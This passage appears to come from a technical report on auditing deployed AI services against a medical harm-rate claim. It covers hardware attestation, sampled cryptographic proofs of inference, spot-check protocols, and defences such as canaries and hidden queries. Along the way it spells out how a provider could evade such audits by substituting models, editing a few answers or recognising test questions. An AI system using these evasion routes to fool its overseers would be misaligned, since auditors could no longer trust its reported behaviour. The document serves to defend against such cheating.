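The method is also less sensitive. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that model equality tests fail to detect substitution when the provider uses another model for 20% or less of its requests. Suppose the declared assistant gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and the developer sends a fifth of all questions to a cheaper one that does so 11% of the time. The overall rate for the public is then 3% (own calculation). The audit must reject at that level, but the test might miss the substitution. It would probably also miss a developer who discards the rare harmful answers, because this changes only a few answers in a hundred.

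A rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a trusted copy for each prompt. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test could not reliably tell 8-bit models from the originals. They also defeated a simpler test, which measures how unlikely the service's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. They adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model to bring this average back to its normal level, and the test then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model because the developer could not change the random numbers that the seed produced.

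### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip identifies the program in a statement called an attestation, which it signs with a key that the manufacturer controls. The auditor can compare the attestation with the fingerprint of the software it tested. If they match, and the software includes the model, hidden instructions, safety filter and sampler, the auditor has evidence that every answer the machine gives comes from the tested system, and doesn't need to see the weights.

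Attestation slows chips only modestly. Song cites measurements on H100 chips, which lost 2.9% of their speed when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% when handling one. The auditor must trust the manufacturer's keys and internal software and assume that nobody can extract secrets by observing the chip from outside. The method also requires particular chips and does not work on some alternatives, such as Google's TPUs.

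An attestation covers one machine, so a developer could attest a few machines and send most users to others. To prevent this, the user's app would have to check the attestation before sending the question. Even on an attested machine, the developer can select favourable seeds if the sealed program accepts seeds from outside.

### Proving a random sample of the computation

A cryptographic proof lets the auditor check a computation without trusting a chip manufacturer, but a complete proof is slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, after 23 days of preparation. Several newer systems therefore prove only a random sample of the computation.

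Lim and Yong (2026) call their version Sampled Layerwise Proofs in *Seal, Then Sample*. They divide the computation into consecutive chunks, and the developer commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. A random challenge then selects which chunks the developer must prove. The developer must also prove the first and last chunks, which link the proof to the question and the answer.

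In their largest run, on Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 chunks in 21 minutes. The auditor checked the proof in 46 seconds without needing the weights. The guarantee covers only the chunks proved. Three of the five were drawn at random from 161, so a single false chunk among those 161 had about a 1.9% chance of being selected. If the developer falsified one of them every time, the auditor would need 160 separate audits for a 95% chance of catching it.

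The challenge has to come from someone other than the developer. If the developer computes it from its own commitment, it can privately change the commitment and try again until none of the false chunks are selected. Lim and Yong found that one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2. At that speed, about three and a half hours of attempts could produce a selection that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each attempt (own calculation).

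For the medical claim, the larger problem is that these proofs cover a different system, a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and greedy decoding. In tests, this version and the ordinary one had the same most likely token only about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore does not show that the randomised assistant gave a particular answer to a user.

FlashProve-Next checks the ordinary arithmetic and the random sampling directly. The developer first publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions, sampling rule and a secret sampling key. The service answers as usual and records intermediate values. Afterwards the developer commits to this record, and then a random draw selects parts of the computation and individual tokens to check. The developer proves in zero knowledge that each selected part is correct within a rounding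 tolerance and that each selected token follows the sampling rule.

The guarantee is that the developer holds a record of a computation that fits the identifier and produced this answer to this request. It allows a share of the computation to lie outside the tolerance and a share of the tokens to break the sampling rule, as long as each share stays below its limit, which is 50% by default. The developer could therefore substitute just under half the tokens in every answer and the guarantee would still be true. Song chose these limits to catch wholesale cheating, such as the use of a cheaper model. Lowering both limits to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the cost by a factor of about 6.6.

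The random checks would catch most heavy substitution even below the limit, but the medical claim is vulnerable to light editing. Under the default settings, 105 checks are for tokens, and one changed token in a 300-token answer has a 70% chance of escaping them all. An assistant with a 3% failure rate would give about 16 harmful answers to 530 questions, but it would pass the audit if it gave only nine. A developer who made seven of the 16 harmless by changing one token in each would have about a 9% chance of escaping detection. If the developer could retry each proof in private, it would need only one or two attempts per answer (own calculation, assuming independent checks). The auditor should therefore supply the random draw after the developer has committed to the record, and FlashProve-Next has a mode for this.

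Song also does not address cheating in which the developer tries several values for the random number that the server contributes to each answer, then keeps the answer it likes best. The proof would be valid every time, so the auditor still needs a rule that gives each request exactly one permitted seed.

Proving an answer still takes much longer than writing it. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote one answer in 5.5 seconds, but proving it took 570 seconds, even with a lighter set of 153 checks. At that rate, one machine would need about three and a half days to prove all 530 answers in the audit (own calculation). Song suggests proving about 1% of a service's answers, chosen at random after the developer has committed to them.

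The auditor has to trust the proof system and its cryptographic assumptions, but not any manufacturer. An honest developer has to keep its rounding within the declared tolerance. In one test of five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed parts of the computation exceeded it. But in a separate test of two small models, a default setting in the PyTorch toolkit pushed many honest results outside the tolerance. A developer who left that setting on would be unable to prove honest answers.

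An auditor that can accept weaker evidence can get much faster proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer reveals a few recorded values along random paths through the computation, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The paper recommends this method where repeated checks make detection likely over time and a developer caught cheating faces a penalty.

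### A correct computation can give harmful advice

All these methods establish that an answer came from a particular system, but not that the system is any good. If a developer commits to an assistant that, in one answer out of five, recommends another gram of paracetamol too early, the developer can still produce a valid proof for each harmful answer.

Lim and Yong encountered a harmless example of this when they first converted the small model TinyLlama to whole-number arithmetic. The conversion kept too little precision, so the model produced nonsense. A proof would have confirmed that the model had computed the nonsense correctly. For the same reason, a proof cannot reveal a flaw that someone planted in the weights before the developer committed to them.

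Physicians still have to mark a sample of answers to measure the harm rate. The methods in this section let the auditor extend that result to the public service, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. Suppose the test shows that less than 3% of the committed system's answers are harmful. The auditor then checks 299 randomly chosen public answers and finds that the committed system produced them all. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of public answers came from anything else. Even if all of those were harmful, the public service's harm rate would be below 4%. To certify a limit of 3% for the public service, the auditor would have to test the committed system against a limit of about 2%. The two steps together have at most a 10% chance of error. If a check recognised a substitute only half the time, the auditor would need 598 public answers (own calculation).

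### When a certificate should end

Developers change their systems often. If every change ended the certificate for the medical claim, it might not survive a week. If developers could decide for themselves which changes were minor, it would mean little. A workable rule is to ask whether the change could alter how often each answer occurs:

| Change | Certificate |
|---|---|
| New weights, or another model for some of the requests | Ends |
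| New hidden instructions, prompt format, safety filter or way of splitting text into tokens | Ends |
| New temperature, limit on reasoning or number of answers generated per request | Ends |
| Lower precision for weights or working memory | Ends |
| New type or number of chips, or new serving software | Suspended until a comparison test |
| New secret sampling key, committed in advance | Continues |
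| Different server load or scheduling | Continues, if the test covered ordinary variation in load |

The table largely follows how FlashProve-Next assigns identifiers. Versions of a service that differ only in scheduling share an identifier, while a change to the weights, number formats or hidden instructions requires a new one. A new sampling key also requires a new identifier, but the certificate can remain valid because the new random choices come from the same distribution. As with seeds, the developer must commit to the key before seeing the answers it produces.

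The list includes small changes because nobody can tell from the size of an edit how much it will alter the harm rate. For example, adding a few words that tell the system to keep answers short might remove the warnings that made some answers safe.

The case of new chips is less clear. The 9% variation that Yuan and colleagues found is a reason for caution, but some of it may be chance. In a long chain of reasoning, a rounding difference can act like a new random choice, so two set-ups could differ on one set of questions and still have the same long-run failure rate. To find out, the auditor can run the old and new set-ups on a fresh sample of questions and have physicians mark both sets of answers without knowing which is which.

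Retesting after each change would be a heavy burden, because marking a new 530-question test would take the two physicians about 35 hours in total, at two minutes each per answer (own calculation). A developer could retest less often by releasing several changes together. It could also send medical questions to a certified version that it leaves unchanged while it updates the rest of the service. The program that decides which questions are medical would then be part of the certified system, because any medical question it missed would go to an untested model.

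The certificate should state the tested system's identifier, so that anyone can see when the developer has announced a different one. It also needs an expiry date, because the system's answers can change even when the developer has changed nothing. For instance, an assistant that searches the web may find different pages next month, and proofs like FlashProve-Next's do not show whether those pages are accurate.

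## Making the developer do most of the testing

A 530-question test of the chat assistant takes the auditor's physicians about 35 hours, and many updates require a new test. The developer could do most of this work, since it gains most from a certificate. The auditor would then need a way to check the results that takes much less work than producing them.

Computer scientists call such a check an interactive proof of proximity. The auditor reads only a small part of the data, questions the developer about the rest, and distinguishes true claims from claims that are far from true. Couteau and colleagues design such proofs for failure rates and similar averages. Their guarantees hold even if the developer has unlimited computing power and knows all the data in advance, as long as it cannot predict the auditor's random choices.

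### The spot check

In the simplest version, the developer marks a large sample and the auditor rechecks a small part of it. Suppose the auditor draws 5,000 questions from the population named in the medical claim. The developer runs the committed assistant on all of them, has physicians mark the answers and commits to the marks. The auditor then picks 200 answers at random and has its own physicians mark them. It accepts the claim if the developer reported at most 65 failures and the two sets of marks agree on all 200 answers.

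An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% fails this audit about 2% of the time by chance, because of which questions are drawn. An assistant with a true rate of 3% gives about 150 harmful answers, so its developer has to falsely mark about 85 of them as harmless to pass. The chance that the auditor's 200 picks include none of these false marks is under 4%. The auditor's physicians spend about 13 hours instead of 35, while the developer's spend about 333 (own calculation, assuming that honest physicians always agree).

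Spot checks save the auditor more work when the two rates being compared are closer together. To distinguish a rate of 1% from 1.1%, an auditor working alone needs about 112,000 marked answers. If it spot-checks the developer's marking instead, it needs about 6,000, and the developer marks about 450,000 (own calculation, allowing a 5% error for the draw of questions and another 5% for the recheck).

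The auditor does much less work because it only has to find one false mark, while the developer has to measure a rate. Halving the error of that measurement takes four times as many answers, so the developer's work grows in proportion to 1/g². If a fraction f of the marks is false, about 3/f random checks find at least one false mark with 95% probability. A developer with a false claim has to falsify a fraction of roughly g, so the auditor's work grows in proportion to 1/g.

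### The splitting protocol

Couteau and colleagues also adapt a protocol in which the developer reports totals instead of individual marks. A small example with eight answers, of which numbers 3 and 6 are harmful, shows the messages:

1. The auditor sends the eight questions.
2. The developer runs the assistant, marks the answers and reports a false total of one harmful answer.
3. The auditor checks that this total fits the claimed rate. It then secretly picks one answer at random, say number 3.
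4. The developer splits its total in two: no harmful answers among numbers 1–4, and one among numbers 5–8. The auditor checks that the parts add up to one and asks to continue with 1–4.
5. The developer reports none among 1–2 and none among 3–4. The auditor asks to continue with 3–4.
6. The developer reports that 3 and 4 are both harmless.
7. The auditor marks answer 3 itself, finds it harmful and records a mismatch.

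The developer always has to state both parts before it learns which one the auditor will follow. In this example, the auditor would have found nothing wrong if it had picked any of the other seven answers, so the developer had a one in eight chance of being caught.

The developer could not have lowered that chance by splitting the total differently. The reported total is one too low for eight answers, a shortfall of 1/8 per answer. After the first split, the shortfall is 1/4 per answer in the first half and zero in the second. The auditor's secret pick is equally likely to lie in either half, so the average is still 1/8. At later splits the developer can shift the shortfall between the two parts, but the parts must add up to a total it has already stated, so the average stays at 1/8. Once a single answer is left, the shortfall is 1 if the developer marked a harmful answer as harmless, 0 if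 the mark is right, and −1 if the developer marked a harmless answer as harmful. These values can average 1/8 only if the auditor finds a false mark at least one time in eight.

The same argument applies to samples of any size. If the reported total is wrong by 1% of the sample, each run through the splits has at least a 1% chance of exposing a false mark. The developer may split the total differently in each run, but this doesn't help it, because every run starts from the same total.

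A spot check of a single answer would have had the same one in eight chance of finding one false mark among eight. Splitting only reduces the amount of communication, and for most audits the saving is trivial, since even 300,000 yes-or-no marks fit into about 38 kilobytes (own calculation). Couteau and colleagues call the saving minor when the auditor has to send the developer a long list of real questions anyway. It becomes noticeable when a short seed determines all the questions, because the list of marks would then be by far the longest message.

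Honest physicians sometimes disagree, so Couteau and colleagues' full protocol allows some mismatches. The auditor goes through the splits many times and accepts if the share of mismatches is at most g/2.

### What the proofs cost

The best protocols of this kind need on the order of 1/g² evaluations from the developer and 1/g from the auditor, where an evaluation means running the system on one input and marking the output. *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) introduced proofs in which the honest developer, like the auditor, reads only a small part of the data. Its protocol for this problem needed on the order of 1/g³ evaluations from the developer.

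Couteau and colleagues prove that a protocol meant to work for any claimed rate cannot improve on these orders. If the true failure rate exceeds the claimed one by slightly more than g, a dishonest developer can behave exactly as if the surplus failures were passes, and an auditor who makes far fewer than 1/g checks will probably miss all of these failures. The developer's number of evaluations cannot be much lower either, because if the two parties together needed far fewer than 1/g² evaluations, the auditor could run both sides of the protocol itself and measure the rate with fewer samples than is statistically possible.

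They also show that honest developers cannot avoid some risk of having a true claim rejected. A protocol without this risk would require the developer and auditor to examine a fixed share of the whole population between them, unless the claimed rate was close to 0% or 100%.

The actual numbers depend on constants that these orders leave out. The table gives the evaluations needed for tolerance gaps of 1 and 5 percentage points, with a 5% error allowed for each check:

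| Method | Auditor, 1 point | Developer, 1 point | Auditor, 5 points | Developer, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by the auditor alone | 73,778 | 0 | 2,952 | 0 |
| Splitting protocol that tolerates disagreement | 13,154 | 1,753,805 | 2,631 | 70,153 |
| Exact spot check | 598 | 295,111 | 119 | 11,805 |

The spot check allows half of the gap for false reporting and half for chance in which questions are drawn. Each allowance can fail 5% of the time, so a false claim could pass up to 10% of the time. To hold the total to 5%, the auditor would have to make 736 checks and the developer would have to run about 351,000 evaluations. These figures are our own calculation, which uses Hoeffding's inequality for the samples and the published constants for the splitting protocol, and assumes no actual disagreement.

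The tolerant protocol requires many runs because the auditor counts mismatches instead of looking for a single one. With a gap of 1 point, the auditor accepts up to 65 mismatches in 13,154 runs, whereas a false claim would produce at least 99 on average, and fewer runs would make these harder to tell apart. With a gap of 5 points, the protocol reduces the auditor's work by only 11% and requires 70,153 evaluations from the developer, which few auditors would find worthwhile.

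Even the first row overstates what the auditor needs for the medical claim, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose at low failure rates and the table's figures also allow for errors in both directions. An auditor working alone can distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate with about 1,550 answers (own calculation, normal approximation). For such a claim, the exact spot check still saves more than half of the auditor's work, but the tolerant protocol with its published constants would multiply that work by eight. A more careful analysis could lower those constants, though probably not enough to make the protocol worth using for rates this close to zero.

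### Honest runs that disagree

A spot check compares two results for the same question, and two honest runs with different seeds can disagree. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time on every question, and the developer's run of one question passed. If the auditor reruns that question and gets a harmful answer, the auditor cannot tell whether the developer lied or the different seed changed the result.

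Two such runs disagree on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of questions. If the auditor rejected at the first mismatch, an honest developer would fail 98% of audits with 200 checks (own calculation). The auditor would therefore have to use the tolerant protocol, which requires a gap of more than twice the average disagreement, or about 4 percentage points. The gap in the medical claim is half that. With a gap of 5 points the protocol would work, but the auditor would need about 61,000 evaluations, compared with 2,952 for sampling alone (own calculation from the published constants).

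If a system fails 1% of the time, two runs would disagree on at most about 2% of questions, and they would never disagree if it always failed on the same ones. If harmful answers recur as strongly as clinically unacceptable ones did when Xiao and colleagues repeated their questions to ChatGPT-5.5, the runs would disagree on only about 0.4% of questions (own calculation). The factor of two is also cautious because it allows for disagreements that all point the same way. Chance differences between reruns mostly cancel out, so a protocol designed for reruns might work with a smaller gap. But an auditor would have to know the disagreement rate before relying on any of this, and the tolerant protocol does not test whether disagreement stays within its assumed limit.

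Seed access removes the problem because the auditor can treat the seed as part of the input. Each test item is then a pair (x, r) of a question and a seed, with a fixed answer f(x, r) that both parties should get. The average over random pairs is the same failure rate as before, because it covers both the questions people ask and the seeds the service might draw. The developer can therefore mark 5,000 pairs and the auditor can recheck 200 of them exactly. Differences in rounding between chips can still change an answer, so the auditor should mark the developer's recorded answer and check separately that the committed system produced it.

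### Honest physicians who disagree

Physicians would still sometimes disagree about the same answer. If they agreed as closely as Xiao and colleagues' physicians did on major safety errors (a kappa of 0.91), and 1% of answers were harmful, the auditor's and developer's marks would differ on about 0.18% of answers. An honest developer would then have a 30% chance of at least one mismatch in 200 checks. The auditor could allow two mismatches and make 400 checks, which would keep the chance of each error close to 5% or below (own calculation). This would save much less work than making 200 checks, since the auditor would need to mark 530 answers on its own. A neutral third physician could settle each disputed mark, but could not tell whether the developer had made an honest mistake or lied.

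Larger disagreements can make an audit impossible. Suppose the developer's and auditor's physicians may disagree on up to 1% of answers, and the auditor's physicians would mark 2% of all answers harmful. The developer's honest rate could then be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The auditor cannot see what the developer's physicians honestly thought, so no number of checks can distinguish an honest rate of 1% from one of 3%. Couteau and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no marks, no protocol works when the gap between the rates it must distinguish is less than twice the permitted disagreement. Their protocol certifies the rate according to the developer's marks, so if the standard refers to the auditor's judgement, the certified rate could be off by the full average disagreement.

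For graded ratings, the auditor can reuse the random cut-off that turns them into yes-or-no marks, and record a mismatch when only one of the two ratings reaches it. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 3 and 2 then produce a mismatch one time in four, so small differences can lead to many mismatches if they are common. Another version ignores differences below an agreed size. In one of Couteau and colleagues' examples, where the two parties' scores always differ by at most a tenth of the scale and the gap is 21 percentage points, the auditor needs about an eighth as many checks with this version (own calculation from the published constants).

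### Real and generated questions

The developer's help reduces how many answers the auditor has to mark, but generally not how many real questions the auditor has to collect. A dishonest developer can act just as an honest one would if the public asked easier questions, so the auditor can learn which questions people really ask only from its own sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates well away from 0% and 100%, this sample must contain on the order of 1/g² questions, whatever the developer does and however long the exchange lasts.

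The auditor needs fewer questions when the claimed failure rate is near zero. About 300 are enough to distinguish an assistant that never fails from one that fails more than 1% of the time. The medical claim lies between these extremes, but a spot check still needs a larger sample than the auditor would use if it tested alone, which is why the earlier example had 5,000 questions. The auditor can easily draw these from the developer's committed list, if it can check that the list is complete.

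Generating the questions avoids the collection problem. A public program turns each random number into a question, so a short seed specifies the entire test set. For a gap of 1 percentage point, the developer generates and answers 295,111 questions, and the auditor generates only the 598 it checks.

Several auditors can reuse the developer's work. Once a beacon has fixed the test set, the developer evaluates it once, and each auditor checks its own random selection. Ten auditors working alone would need 737,780 evaluations in total for a gap of 1 point. With a shared test set, they would need 5,980 and the developer 295,111. The developer could also support ten criteria, such as harmfulness and accuracy, by enlarging the set to about 479,000 questions (own calculation from the published formula). It would run the assistant only once per question, but each criterion that needs human judgement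 would have to be marked separately.

The commitment, beacon value and challenge still come in the same order, but a developer making a false claim gets another chance to escape detection with each new auditor. If each of ten auditors has a 5% chance of missing the false marks, the chance that at least one misses them is 40%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, each auditor would have to make about 1,060 checks instead of 598 (own calculation, assuming independent selections).

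Couteau and colleagues' guarantees assume that the model is fixed before anyone knows the questions. This is ensured for the first audit if the developer commits to a model before the questions are drawn. But a shared test set is public from then on, and a developer can train the next version on it, so each new version needs a new test set.

### Whether generated questions resemble real ones

To extend a certificate from generated questions to the public's real ones, the auditor needs a limit on τ, the measure of how far the generated and real populations differ. Usually nobody can measure τ. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reports that it takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples to tell whether n yes-or-no features are spread evenly over all their combinations or are far from even. With 100 features, such as whether a question mentions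 a child or a fever, that is about 10^15 samples.

Perhaps the developer could prove that its generator is faithful, just as it helps to prove a failure rate. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, began the study of such proofs for distributions, meaning the probabilities with which different values occur. They found that, for some properties, an auditor who keeps its random choices private needs exponentially fewer samples than it would without the developer's help. If the auditor reveals each choice as soon as it makes it, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least of the order of the number of samples it would need without help. For the property of being spread evenly, a written proof that the auditor reads without asking questions reduces the number of samples by at most a constant factor, however long the proof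 is.

Later protocols greatly reduced the auditor's work. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum on measuring how far a distribution over N values is from even. An auditor working alone needs nearly N samples, but with a developer's help it needs only about √N. Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion combinations, so the auditor would need roughly a million samples instead of roughly a trillion (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

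The obstacle is the number of samples the developer must draw. *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) shows that whenever the auditor reduces its own testing in this way, the honest developer must draw at least on the order of N samples. For the 40 features, that is about a trillion real questions, far more than any medical service receives. The same holds for several other natural properties, including some that an auditor could test alone with far fewer than N samples.

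The argument resembles the earlier one about an auditor playing both parts. If the honest developer has seen only a small part of the possible values, its messages contain little that the auditor could not invent. In the simplest case, the auditor can imitate them without drawing any samples on the developer's behalf. If a proof worked with such messages, the auditor could test the property alone with the same small number of samples, which earlier results rule out. This obstacle does not apply to a harm rate, because each answer contributes only a yes or a no, so the number of possible questions does not matter.

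Bun and colleagues propose a more modest comparison that is feasible. It compares two populations using only a limited class of rules, such as small decision trees. In one of their examples, it tests whether any simple rule picks out a subgroup that is overrepresented among patients with a disease. The comparison then needs at most on the order of d/ε² samples, where ε is the smallest difference that matters and d, the VC dimension, measures how varied the rules are.

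For the medical claim, an auditor might list 1,000 rules that a computer can apply, such as "mentions a child" or "contains a spelling mistake". About 53,000 real questions would be enough to estimate the share that meets each rule, with 95% confidence that all 1,000 estimates are within 1 percentage point (own calculation, Hoeffding's inequality). Nobody would have to answer or mark these questions, so comparing them with the generated ones would take fairly little work. If a share differed between the two sets, the developer could correct the generator.

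Even if the shares match, the harm rates may still differ, because harmful answers may depend on something that none of the rules captures. The auditor could add "the assistant answers this question harmfully" to the list, but physicians would then have to mark answers to real questions, which is the work that using generated questions was meant to avoid. Generated questions are therefore better suited to frequent retests between audits that use real ones.

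### Claims that no other model would do much better

A developer might claim that its model is about as accurate as any model of its kind could be. An auditor cannot confirm this from the model's error rate alone, because an error rate of 10% is excellent if the best possible rate is 9.8% but poor if it is 3%. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification for such claims.

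Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, give a precise definition. With high probability, the auditor must either reject or end up with a model whose error is at most

α × (lowest error in the class) + ε

where α is at least 1 and ε is a small allowance. A dishonest developer must not be able to make the auditor accept anything much worse, and an honest one must usually succeed.

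In one of the original protocols, the auditor needs the correct labels for particular inputs but has only a random collection of labelled examples. The auditor asks the developer for the missing labels and mixes in some inputs whose labels it already knows. A developer who lies often will probably lie about one of those.

The savings depend on the kind of model. If the models in the class use only k features of each input, Gur and colleagues' auditor needs order 2^k random examples when the inputs are evenly distributed. For five features, this is a constant times 32, whether each patient's record contains 50 features or 50,000. Goldwasser and colleagues found another class for which checking takes nearly as many samples as training. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove a general lower bound of order √d/ε² samples, where d is again the VC dimension.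 Gur and colleagues also show that the problem becomes trivial if the honest developer may use unlimited computing power, so a useful protocol has to limit the developer's work too.

Most of these protocols require the developer to answer questions in every audit. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces the exchange with a certificate that anyone can check against their own data. The method treats training as a series of k questions about averages, such as how a small change to the model would affect its average error. The developer publishes all k answers with the finished model. A hospital can then check them on its own patients' records. If the answers pass the check, the model is as valid for those patients as if the hospital had trained it on their records by the same method, even if the developer used records from another country.

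The hospital needs far less data than the developer because it sees all the questions at once. During training, each question depends on earlier answers, so it is easy to mistake accidents in the data for real patterns. For k questions, the number of samples needed therefore grows roughly with √k for the best training methods, but only with log k for the hospital. To check 10,000 averages to within 1 percentage point, the hospital would need about 64,500 records, 3.5 times as many as for a single average (own calculation, Hoeffding's inequality with 5% error).

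If training uses random numbers, the published method covers only algorithms that draw them in a small, fixed number of stages, and its security proof treats a hash function as perfectly random. The hospital also has to retrace the training algorithm step by step, which takes about as long as running it. Even a hospital with plenty of patient records therefore cannot use the method on a large language model.

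## Detecting answers prepared for the auditor

If an auditor has only black-box access, a developer who recognises its questions can prepare better answers for them, because the auditor cannot check that the questions went to the system the public uses. An auditor with the model's weights and seeds can make that check.

A Reuters investigation of Meta, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes a case of this kind. Meta runs a searchable public library of the ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Japanese regulators searched it to judge how well the company was tackling scams. According to internal documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators,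 and journalists". In the last four days of the effort, the staff found no scam ads. Japan did not introduce the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared, and the company went on to use the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

Meta denies that this was misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But a real improvement can still distort a test. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes 5% of the scam ads, but the same searches would then find none.

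### How few answers a developer has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a developer must falsify to pass a fairness audit, using statistical parity as their example. If two groups receive favourable decisions at rates p₁ and p₀, the disparity is d = p₁ − p₀, and the system passes if |d| ≤ ε.

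Changing one decision in a group of n₁ people moves p₁ by 1/n₁ and leaves p₀ alone. The same holds for the other group, so one change has the most effect in the smaller group, where it moves the disparity by 1/n_min. To bring the disparity down from |d| to ε, the developer therefore has to change at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

decisions, rounded up. Suppose a lender's model approves 112 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, and the permitted disparity is 5 percentage points. The actual disparity is 6 points. Refusing two of the approved men brings it down to 5, so two false answers out of 400 are enough. If the test instead covered 360 men and 40 women, a single change among the women would move the disparity by 2.5 points.

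In the medical audit, as calculated earlier, an assistant with a 3% failure rate passes if its developer replaces about seven of its 16 harmful answers. The auditor cannot expose a replacement just by asking again from another account, because a randomised assistant might give a different answer even if the developer had replaced nothing.

### Undeclared questions

The simplest defence is for the auditor to send its questions without identifying itself, through ordinary accounts and in the wording and at the pace of ordinary users. This works only if the developer cannot recognise the questions. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify companies in advance, so the developer at least knows when to look for them.

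A developer can weaken the test by recognising only some of the auditor's questions. If it recognised a third of them and answered those safely, an assistant with a 3% failure rate would appear to fail 2% of the time. The assistant's chance of passing the 530-question audit would rise from 4.3% to about 38% (own calculation, assuming recognition is unrelated to how hard the question is).

An auditor can also send one random sample of questions openly and another through ordinary accounts. A higher failure rate in the undeclared sample is evidence of special treatment. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real difference, the auditor would need about 1,060 marked answers in each sample (own calculation, normal approximation).

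### Canary items

A canary item is a test item whose correct or deployed answer the auditor already knows. The auditor mixes k of them into the test, and any canary with an altered answer exposes the developer. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where m is the number of altered answers among n, and q is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a canary. The formula assumes that a canary is as likely to be altered as any other item.

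For the lender who changes two answers in 400, with q = 0.8, five canaries detect the fraud 2% of the time and 50 canaries 18% of the time. A 95% chance of detection would take about 750 canaries, more items than the whole test contains (own calculation).

In the medical audit, the choice of canaries matters more than their number. The auditor needs questions that the public service is known to answer harmfully, because a dishonest developer replaces harmful answers with safe ones. A canary that the assistant already answers safely can't reveal this substitution. Knowing the correct answer doesn't help either, because the falsified answer will match it.

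Suppose the auditor adds five of these canaries to the 530 and leaves them out of the count. The developer sees about 21 harmful answers and has to replace 12 to get down to the permitted nine. Each canary has a 57% chance of being among the 12, so with q = 0.8 the five detect the fraud about 95% of the time. Five canaries chosen at random would detect it about 5% of the time (own calculation).

The assistant has to fail on these canaries almost every time. If it failed on each only 90% of the time, an honest developer's assistant would give a safe answer to at least one of the five in 41% of audits (own calculation). The auditor could find reliable failures by asking each question many times beforehand, but unusual repetition may reveal to the developer which questions are canaries. Seed access removes this difficulty, as it does for spot checks. Without it, the auditor should repeat any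 canary that got a safe answer through an ordinary account straight after the audit, in case the developer has fixed the fault.

### Knowledge that the developer does not have

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor that has collected its own set of correctly labelled cases. The auditor accepts the developer's answers only if they are fair and their error rate on those cases is below a threshold, τ. A developer who changes answers to look fair usually makes some of them wrong, which raises the error rate.

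The labels have to be secret, because a developer who knows them can look for a set of answers that is both fair and accurate enough. Such a set always exists unless the auditor's own knowledge already rules out a fair system, so public test sets offer no protection, however large they are. The method also assumes that an honest system would stay below the threshold, since otherwise the auditor would accuse honest developers.

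Secrecy alone does not guarantee detection, which also depends on δ, the distance between the auditor's labels and fairness. If the labels show no disparity, the optimal manipulation always escapes detection, because moving the answers towards fairness also moves them towards the labels. If δ equals τ, the auditor always detects the manipulation. Between these cases, the probability of detection depends on the ratio of δ to τ and the number of questions. The calculation treats every model the auditor considers plausible as equally likely, because the auditor does not know which kinds of model developers build.

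Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on American employment data and photographs of celebrities. To simulate cheating, they took four published methods for making a model fairer and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. Developers could conceal disparities of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in almost all cases was enough to hide all of the original disparity. Asking more questions helped the auditor in only one of the four settings reported, where the model had to recognise whether someone was smiling. Labels for that task are clear and good models make few errors, so the auditor could set a strict threshold. In the other three settings, developers could still conceal some disparity even when the auditor asked 5,000 questions.

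The method would not carry over directly to the medical claim, because replacing harmful answers with safe ones lowers the error rate. The auditor would need private evidence of how often the deployed assistant fails, such as conversations volunteered by users. A much lower error rate in the audit than in those conversations would be suspicious if the two sets of questions were similar.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

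Godinot and colleagues' defence, R²esPIR, shows the developer a long list of possible questions but hides which ones count in the audit. It uses private information retrieval, a way to fetch a database entry without the database's owner learning which one.

Suppose the developer's database holds four marks, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a one in the third position, and encrypts each number. The encryption allows the developer to multiply the encrypted numbers by its own marks and add up the results without decrypting anything. The total, 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1, is still encrypted. Only the auditor can decrypt it, and the developer cannot tell which position held the one.

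The audit has three steps:

1. The parties agree on a large candidate set of questions that represents the system's users.
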